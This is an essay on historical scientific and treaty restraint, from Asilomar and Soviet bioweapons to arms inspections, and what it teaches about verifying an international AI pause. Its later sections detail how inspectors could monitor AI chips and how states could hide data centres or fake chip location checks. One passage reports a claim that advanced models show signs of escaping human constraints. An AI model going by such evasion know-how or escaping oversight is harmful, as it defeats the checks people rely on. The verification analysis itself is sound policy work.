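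The war had changed the physicists' minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the California laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The plan was also easy to enforce, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal. Authors lost only some time, and Szilard had even suggested paying young physicists who had not yet made their names. But the physicists held back only their publications. They continued their research, and the secrecy helped their own side build the bomb. Their success shows that rivals for scientific credit can cooperate against a common enemy, which is easier than giving up a dangerous technology.

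### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists had learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not succeed, but seem to have made no great effort to alert their American colleagues. The CERN Courier notes that even when Germany was close to defeat, few people at the Los Alamos laboratory questioned whether to continue.

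Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was unusual in leaving the bomb project before it was finished. He had joined to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat asked to leave once he learned that Germany had abandoned its programme, and he left before Christmas that year.

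According to Pugwash History (2009), American security officers compiled a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The authorities forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and his belongings disappeared on the train journey home. He did not publish his account until 1985. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, warns that the familiar story that Rotblat left for purely ethical reasons is too simple. Rotblat also had a wife in Poland and had not heard from her since the war began.

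Rotblat later wrote that some colleagues stayed on the project out of scientific curiosity, some because the bomb might save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. None of these motives requires dishonesty. One resignation could not stop the project, and secrecy kept Rotblat's reasons from influencing anyone else. In July 1945, Szilard and about 70 other scientists in Chicago signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender. It did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

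### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned an experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. He planned to insert DNA from a virus that can cause cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, raised concerns about the experiment's safety. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted his colleagues and put the experiment on hold, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015).

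In 1973 a new method made it far easier to combine DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments it considered most dangerous. Herzog and Parson (2016) report in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* that although some researchers thought the danger imaginary and nobody had the power to stop them, they all complied.

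The following February, some 150 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide what to do next. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, writes that most were American scientists and that 16 journalists attended. The participants voted to resume most of the research, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a continued ban on the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. The accidents people had feared never happened, and the NIH soon relaxed the rules.

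In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) says the meeting has become a near-mythic precedent for scientists governing themselves. The best evidence that scientists did govern themselves is that everyone observed the moratorium before any funder enforced it. Berg and his colleagues also drew attention to dangers in their own work when they could have kept quiet.

But the moratorium required little of researchers. It lasted seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment, and researchers had good reason to expect to resume soon. Alexander Capron, who took part in the meeting, recalled that the participants were mostly excited about doing the work, according to WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*. The field was also small. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today, with more scientists,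 fiercer competition and greater commercial pressure.

The scientists were not entirely independent of the authorities. The NIH and another federal agency paid for the meeting, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues acknowledged in their report. The NIH also funded most of the field, so a laboratory that ignored its later rules risked losing that money. Many participants wanted to avoid legislation, and on the last evening a law professor frightened them by explaining who might be liable if someone got hurt. Companies followed the rules voluntarily while Congress was considering stricter ones. Scientists and companies therefore regulated themselves partly because they feared outside control.

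Scientists sometimes broke the rules when they were competing. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to copy the gene for rat insulin and used biological material that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers later said that they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with certified material.

The organisers also kept the hardest questions, biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, off the agenda. Two of the organisers, Berg and David Baltimore, later said that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific matters. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, points out that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret biological weapons programme. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), an opinion article from the Genetic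 Literacy Project, argues that scientists are too self-interested and too unrepresentative to settle the wider ethical questions.

Berg also kept quiet about a conflict of interest. A few weeks before the meeting, he discovered that his university, Stanford, and the University of California had applied for a patent on a key technique. He had no part in the patent, but he didn't disclose it because the whole effort might have looked like a way to get rich. The patent eventually earned about $255 million, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025).

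Scientists were biased by their interest in their own research as well as by money. Berg and two other prominent participants noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had affected his own work. This fits motivated reasoning, though people may also have known more about their own experiments. Grace doubts that the group would have readily stopped a large area of research over a moderate but unproven risk, but nobody can check this because the danger turned out to be slight.

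Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree on a short, narrow pause and keep to it. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept a long one, or one that would end their careers or cost them a fortune.

### Two pauses in research on dangerous viruses

In 2011, researchers in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Biologists call experiments that give a virus new abilities gain-of-function research. Supporters say this research helps the world prepare for a pandemic, while critics fear it could start one.

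An American advisory panel recommended censoring the two papers. A few weeks later, in January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause, as Popular Science's *A New Moratorium on Research Into Engineered Avian Flu* reported. They planned to stop for 60 days but extended the pause to about a year. No one is known to have broken it. Both papers still appeared in full in 2012, so the pause, unlike Breit's committee, did not keep existing results secret.

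The flu researchers who paused their work together said they wanted time to explain its benefits and their precautions. Herzog and Parson conclude that the researchers saw unfounded public fear as the main problem and wanted to keep control of the decision. The researchers decided for themselves when to resume, and announced it in early 2013, before the NIH had finished its risk assessment and while most countries still had no specific rules for such experiments. One critic called the year's debate an "academic exercise of self-justification".

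In 2014, several safety lapses at American government laboratories revived the controversy. That October the government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*). It also asked privately funded scientists to stop voluntarily. The pause affected only about two dozen experiments, but some researchers protested that it delayed work on vaccines and hindered the response to an outbreak of MERS.

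Officials expected the pause to last about a year. It lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with a special review of proposals that might create a pandemic virus. By 2019 reviewers had allowed both of the original flu laboratories to resume such work. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The earlier funding pause lasted three times as long as the researchers' own and did not depend on their agreement, but it could not bind private laboratories or those in other countries.

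### He Jiankui's edited babies

Editing the genes of a human embryo can change every cell in the resulting child, and the changes can pass to later generations. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create children from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade creating such children, but carried no criminal penalty.

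In November 2018, a journalist revealed that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had been trying to create gene-edited babies. He Jiankui then announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. The experiment offered the children little medical benefit, since doctors can already prevent a father from passing HIV to his child, and it risked unintended changes to their DNA.

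He seems to have expected admiration. In 2017 the American national academies had said that trials of embryo editing might one day be acceptable under strict conditions, and he cited their report to support his work. When a norm has exceptions, researchers who want to go ahead can treat them as permission.

Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy months before the announcement and objected privately, but did not make it public. Several other American researchers had known or suspected what He was planning, and some had tried to talk him out of it. Because of the norm, these scientists believed the experiment was wrong, but they had no clear duty to report it and no obvious place to do so.

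A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. In March 2019, scientists from seven countries called for a moratorium on creating gene-edited children and for an international governance system, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). Berg was among them. No other birth of a gene-edited child has become public since 2019, so the norm may well be holding now that penalties support it. But commercial interest is growing. By late 2025 the American start-up Preventive had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

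He Jiankui's case differs from the pauses in virus research because a small team could do the work in private with ordinary equipment. When that is possible, a norm offers little protection even if nearly everyone accepts it.

### The call not to build mirror life

Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known living things build their DNA from right-handed components and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check could not infect it. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to support the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

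Some of the scientists who called for a stop to work on mirror cells had been working towards them themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up that goal after studying the dangers. This is more impressive than asking others to stop, though it was fairly easy at such an early stage. The group thought building a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and no company was selling one. The group did not ask anyone to stop making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

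The proposal has since gained support. Scientists, officials and activists discussed it at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the original meeting. Cobb, who took part, reports that participants endorsed statements on mirror life and other dangers, though a statement needed the backing of only about a tenth of those present. Later that year a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. The restraint still depends mainly on voluntary compliance by scientists and funders.

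The hardest remaining question is where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure in a cell that makes proteins, would help companies produce mirror drugs but would also remove a major obstacle to building a mirror cell. If researchers rule out only the finished organism, the last step may become easy enough for one reckless team to take. If they stop much earlier, more people will have to give up useful work, and agreement will be harder to keep.

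### The cases that history leaves out

These episodes are famous, which makes them a poor sample. A laboratory that drops a dangerous idea seldom leaves a record, while one that goes ahead may publish a paper or cause an accident. Suppose scientists consider 100 dangerous projects and drop 90 of them. If historians hear about all ten that went ahead but only nine of the 90 that were dropped, restraint will appear to have failed more than half the time, although it succeeded nine times in ten.

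Administrative records can reveal some cases of blocked research that few people have heard of. *Science Experiments Blocked Due to Safety Risks* (Aftergood, 2015) reports that American researchers submitted 618 proposals between 2006 and 2013 for experiments that might fall under special restrictions on dangerous pathogens and toxins. Regulators found that 91 did, and they declined to approve 60 of those. Because regulators made these decisions, the cases are better evidence for outside review than for voluntary restraint.

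The record can also overstate restraint, because secret violations may never come to light and people sometimes describe a failure as a moral choice. The Federation of American Scientists credits German physicists with playing down the atomic bomb to keep it from Hitler. Many historians doubt this, partly because British intelligence secretly recorded the captured physicists in August 1945, and the recordings suggest they had not fully understood how to make a bomb.

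The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has looked beyond the famous cases and compiled about 160 possible examples of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that restraint is more common than most people think. But many of his examples have little to do with conscience. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, and other projects ended because of high costs or bureaucratic rivalry. He finds real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases, so the total doesn't measure how often people chose to forgo a technology they wanted.

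A smaller collection, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, covers technologies that people had an incentive to pursue but did not. It lists three cases that AI Impacts has investigated and about a dozen that it has not. One of the three is geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate to limit global warming. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of that amount in costs, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most experiments. Much of that opposition was a taboo among researchers. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years.

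The investigators' main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue the research. The benefits of a cooler climate would spread across the world, so no company could make trillions of dollars by providing them. AI companies can charge for what they build, which gives them a much stronger reason to continue.

In another of the three cases, holding back may have done harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could have tested vaccines by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but ethical rules and review boards stood in the way. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Abandoning a technology should therefore not always count as a success, because it can reflect excessive caution rather than good judgement.

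Maas also cautions against applying the historical record too confidently to AI. Past restraint was often easier because a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. All three conditions apply less to AI, which earns money at every stage and which many companies and countries are developing at once. Mirror life is closer to the cases where restraint was easier, because its developers could stop before they had any customers.

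## Arms treaties and the conduct of states

When a government breaks a treaty, the other parties have to detect the violation themselves and decide how to respond. Treaties on weapons and pollution have differed widely in how easily governments could do either.

| Agreement | How others could detect cheating | What a cheat could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Spies and defectors | A complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto |
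| Nuclear safeguards in Iraq before 1991 | Inspectors who in practice saw only what Iraq declared | Referral to the Security Council |
| Nuclear safeguards in Iraq after 1991 | Inspectors who could go anywhere | Continued sanctions and the threat of force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Inspectors until 2001, then satellites and spies | The other side's withdrawal |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Trade records and measurements of the air | Trade restrictions and loss of aid |
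| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Inspectors at declared sites, and elsewhere on request | Loss of treaty rights, or referral to the Security Council |

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons for states that joined, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. It allowed defensive research and provided for no inspectors.

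The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while already violating its main provisions, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Its leaders had decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a large new programme based on genetic engineering. Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise, did much of the work. Davis (1999) estimates in *Nuclear blindness* that Biopreparat had 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees at its height, and that the defence ministry's laboratories employed another 15,000.

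The programme grew partly out of distrust. The Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons laboratory in August 1972 and complained that the tour was superficial. KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. The false belief that the United States was making more anthrax may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012).

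Ambition also played a part. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money for a field in which his country had fallen behind. He supposedly said that nobody in the party would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas cannot confirm the remark, and the official documents are still secret, so his account relies heavily on interviews with former weapons scientists. He thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended. But military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals win funding for their favoured projects. Some officials were probably lying to others who believed them.

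In the spring of 1979, someone at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it. The machines ran for several hours, and anthrax spores drifted over the people downwind. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, but the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

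The American government publicly suggested another cause in 1980, but some of its allies and several independent experts thought the evidence weak, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992) recalls. The story about the meat was plausible, since anthrax occurs naturally in the region's soil. According to the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, some scientists pointed out that the spores could have escaped from defensive research, which the convention permitted. Even proof of a leak would therefore not have proved a violation, and no one had the right to inspect the plant.

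The West learned the programme's real size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. Kremlin documents in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that senior officials then chose to continue the cover-up. The defence minister blocked even a modest proposal to exchange some information with the Americans. In May 1990, the official responsible for the arms industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a very selective account of the programme, which suggests that officials were deceiving their own president as well as foreigners. That August, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

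Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted in May 1992 that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He had been the Communist Party's chief in the city when the outbreak happened. He also acknowledged that the Soviet programme had violated the convention, but Russian officials later again claimed it had been purely defensive. Western experts had still not been able to visit the defence ministry's own laboratories when Davis wrote in 1999.

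### What inspectors achieved

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. President Ronald Reagan summed up the treaty's approach with a Russian proverb, "Trust, but verify." The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it. For 13 years, American inspectors also kept a continuous watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

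Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Europe broke the treaty. The United States withdrew in August 2019, partly because the treaty did not restrict China. American intelligence had found the missile without inspectors, so punishing Russia was harder than detecting the missile. Withdrawal was a weak penalty because it freed Russia to deploy the missile openly.

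Inspectors have had similarly mixed results with chemical weapons. They verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, and the United States destroyed the last of these in 2023. Members can also demand an inspection of almost any site in another member's territory at short notice, but none has ever done so. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes. International investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to use sarin and chlorine, and Russia used its Security Council veto to shield Syria.

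Iraq's nuclear programme shows how much the success of inspections depends on where inspectors can go. Iraq had joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. They checked the material Iraq had declared and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council demanded access to any site, and inspectors uncovered and dismantled the programme.

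Those inspectors were right about Iraq again twelve years later, but their findings did not prevent a war. In March 2003 the agency's head reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and American investigators later confirmed that the programme had ended in 1991. Iraq's history of deception had made its denials hard to believe. In 1999, Davis reported that UN inspectors had no confidence that Iraq had abandoned biological weapons, although the American investigators eventually found that it had probably destroyed its stocks by 1992. Inspectors can establish that a country is keeping its word, but other governments may not believe them.

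The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the gases that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the most successful of these agreements. Every country in the United Nations has joined it. Members restricted trade in these gases with non-members, which gave non-members a reason to join, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Anyone can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers.

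However, the incentives were unusually favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain from cutting these gases even if no other country did, and chemical companies could sell the substitutes. An AI company that gives up a more capable model usually has no equally profitable substitute to sell.

### Nuclear limits since February 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and let each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The two governments had therefore lost much of their ability to check each other well before the treaty ended.

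President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits while the two countries worked on a new agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Donald Trump declined, and his administration called for a new form of arms control that would include China. The association campaigns for disarmament and blames Trump for the lost opportunity. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) gives a similar account, in which Washington wanted a "better" deal and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

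China has been reluctant to join a nuclear arms treaty with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). An equal cap would let China build more weapons, while a freeze would make its disadvantage permanent. On 19 November, the leaders of the three countries met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They had already endorsed that sentence in 2022, and in early December there were still no negotiations.

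### Racing against an imagined rival

Governments that cannot see what a rival is doing may race against a threat that does not exist. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence warned that the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on this supposed "missile gap". By September 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to help reduce the official estimate to between 10 and 25, and the Soviets probably had only about four ready to launch, fewer than the United States already had.

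Honest uncertainty explains only part of the mistake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The highest American estimates came from the Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones. The arms race continued even after the error was discovered. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built enough to overtake it in numbers by about 1970.

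In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how such races can start between states that only want to be safe. A state that arms itself for protection often makes its neighbours less secure. They arm in response, and the first state takes this as proof that they were already dangerous. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If defence is easier and looks different from attack, a state can protect itself without alarming others.

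Biological research fits his worst case, because a laboratory may need to grow a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine against it. AI may fit it too. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own computers or break into another country's, and an inspector who counted the chips in a data centre would not learn which the government intended. Whether AI will favour attackers or defenders is less clear, since defenders can use the same models to fix the flaws first.

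Jervis had also warned that concessions can calm a frightened rival but encourage an aggressive one. Nixon made a large concession by giving up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union responded by expanding its programme. That counts against unilateral restraint, but it does not settle whether mutual inspections would have failed. Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating, while others wanted the weapons regardless. Regular visits could have given the first group better evidence than one disappointing tour.

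### American and Chinese restraint on AI

In both the United States and China, fear of the other country has weakened support for AI rules. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report that American technology lobbyists argued that strict safety rules would hand the American lead to China. Senior legislators from both parties then opposed prominent safety proposals. The Chinese government also retreated from stricter proposals, amid discussion there that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

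Dario Amodei of Anthropic still rejected a pause in November 2026, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so the United States cannot gain enough time by slowing down on its own. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

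Lifland's plan risks letting China use the pause to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The disagreement therefore depends on how long it will take to make AI safe, and on whether Chinese leaders want to win a race or mainly fear losing one.

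An American executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes an analysis under which this amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

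The episode is evidence that governments have some power to stop frontier companies, though not that companies will restrain themselves voluntarily, because Anthropic had to comply. A state that can take models off the market could also enforce an international agreement at home. But other countries would find it hard to rely on this power as it stands, because they cannot see when or why officials use it. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

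Chinese officials have also begun to speak more openly about the dangers of AI. On 3 November, the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, November 2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

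The Chinese government gives up little by publishing an essay, and the essay could be meant to encourage other countries to slow down. But the party also uses Qiushi to tell its own officials how to think about policy, so it would be an odd place for a message aimed only at foreigners. Laws that delayed a Chinese company's product would be stronger evidence.

The two governments also disagree about distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters,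 November 2026) quotes an American official who called distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

The accusation makes negotiation harder, because each side sees the other as acting unfairly. But if the American official is right, the case for racing is also weaker. Companies that rely on copying American models would progress more slowly if the Americans slowed down, so the United States would lose less of its lead by pausing than a simple comparison of the two countries' speed suggests.

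### How inspectors could check an AI agreement

Inspectors have one advantage with AI, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces nearly all the most advanced chips, three firms supply the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Governments could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium.

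Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement on this basis, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries. The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. These limits are strict enough to rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose training took about four times as many operations as the draft would allow.

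In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that countries start by declaring their chips and letting foreign inspectors visit the data centres, check the numbers and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. Future chips might report their own location, and servers around the world could check it by timing how quickly each chip answered. A country that extracted a chip's secret key could fake those answers, so inspectors would still need to visit until the chips were more secure.

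Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun a random part of it on computers that both countries trusted and compare the results. If the log accounted for nearly all the chips' time, too little would be left for a forbidden training run. Another method would limit how much data could pass between small groups of chips. Answering users' questions requires little data to move between groups, but training a large model across many of them requires a great deal.

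Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying, which rely on people and could reveal what the technical layers miss. A cheat would have to defeat all six, but the technical layers still need substantial research before they could withstand a determined government. The methods that rely on people could start much sooner.

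Biopreparat is a reason not to rely on whistleblowers alone. It employed tens of thousands of people, and about 15 years passed before a senior insider revealed its scale to the West. But Soviet scientists had few safe ways to speak out, and nobody had offered them protection or a reward. AI researchers might be easier to reach, but a state could move a secret project to a closed site and choose its staff for their loyalty.

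### Hidden data centres

Monitoring known chips is of little use if a country hides enough others. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre would have to be to escape detection. The last column of the table gives a rough calculation of how long each site would take to reach 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for the draft agreement's ban, if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

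| Size in H100 chips | What might give the site away | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building | About 3 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | About a month |
| 100 | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | About 10 months |

A program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed to run 10,000 advanced AI chips, and missed all the smaller ones. Even large sites could escape notice if a government disguised them. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace most of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site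 with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

A state could break the draft's limit without building superintelligence. A training run a hundred times the limit would take the 10,000 hidden chips about ten months, which would give spies and whistleblowers more time to expose it. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than researchers can with public information. And if inspectors controlled the supply of new chips, a cheating state would have only the chips it had hidden at the start, which would wear out and become outdated.

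Better training methods would make cheating easier. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after a little over four years a developer could match a model trained at the limit of 10²⁴ operations with a run of 10²², which is too small to require monitoring. They would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training, though they acknowledge that this restriction is controversial and would normally be a bad idea.

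A ban on research would be harder to check than a ban on large data centres, because a researcher can develop an idea on a few chips and carry it in her head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods for monitoring secret projects, known organisations and the use of declared chips. Scher and colleagues think the task is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It may not stay manageable if AI systems become able to do the research themselves, because inspectors would then have fewer people to interview.

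### Can rivals agree without trusting each other?

People who think that rivals cannot be trusted can cite the Soviet biological weapons programme as good evidence, because the Soviet government signed a treaty, broke it on an enormous scale and lied about it for two decades. They can also argue that cheating might bring a greater advantage with AI. The Soviet Union did not win the Cold War by secretly producing anthrax, but a country that secretly built superintelligence first might gain a lead that its rivals could never reverse, even if they later exposed the violation.

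Supporters of an agreement reply that this is a reason for inspections. Scher and Thiergart write that verification is crucial whether the motto is "trust but verify" or "distrust and verify". The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their INF missiles while each still had thousands of other nuclear weapons aimed at its rival. Neither had to believe the other was honest. If the rivals are in a stag hunt, inspectors could give each side the confidence to hold back.

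The case for a treaty depends on inspectors finding a violation before it succeeds. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret site. They would probably catch a project that took ten months, since their chance of missing it is only 11%. If the project took three days, they would have about a 2% chance of catching it. Building the site and gathering the chips would take longer than three days, so inspectors should watch for those preparations. For the same reason, an agreement would be safer if it began before anyone had large hidden stocks of chips.

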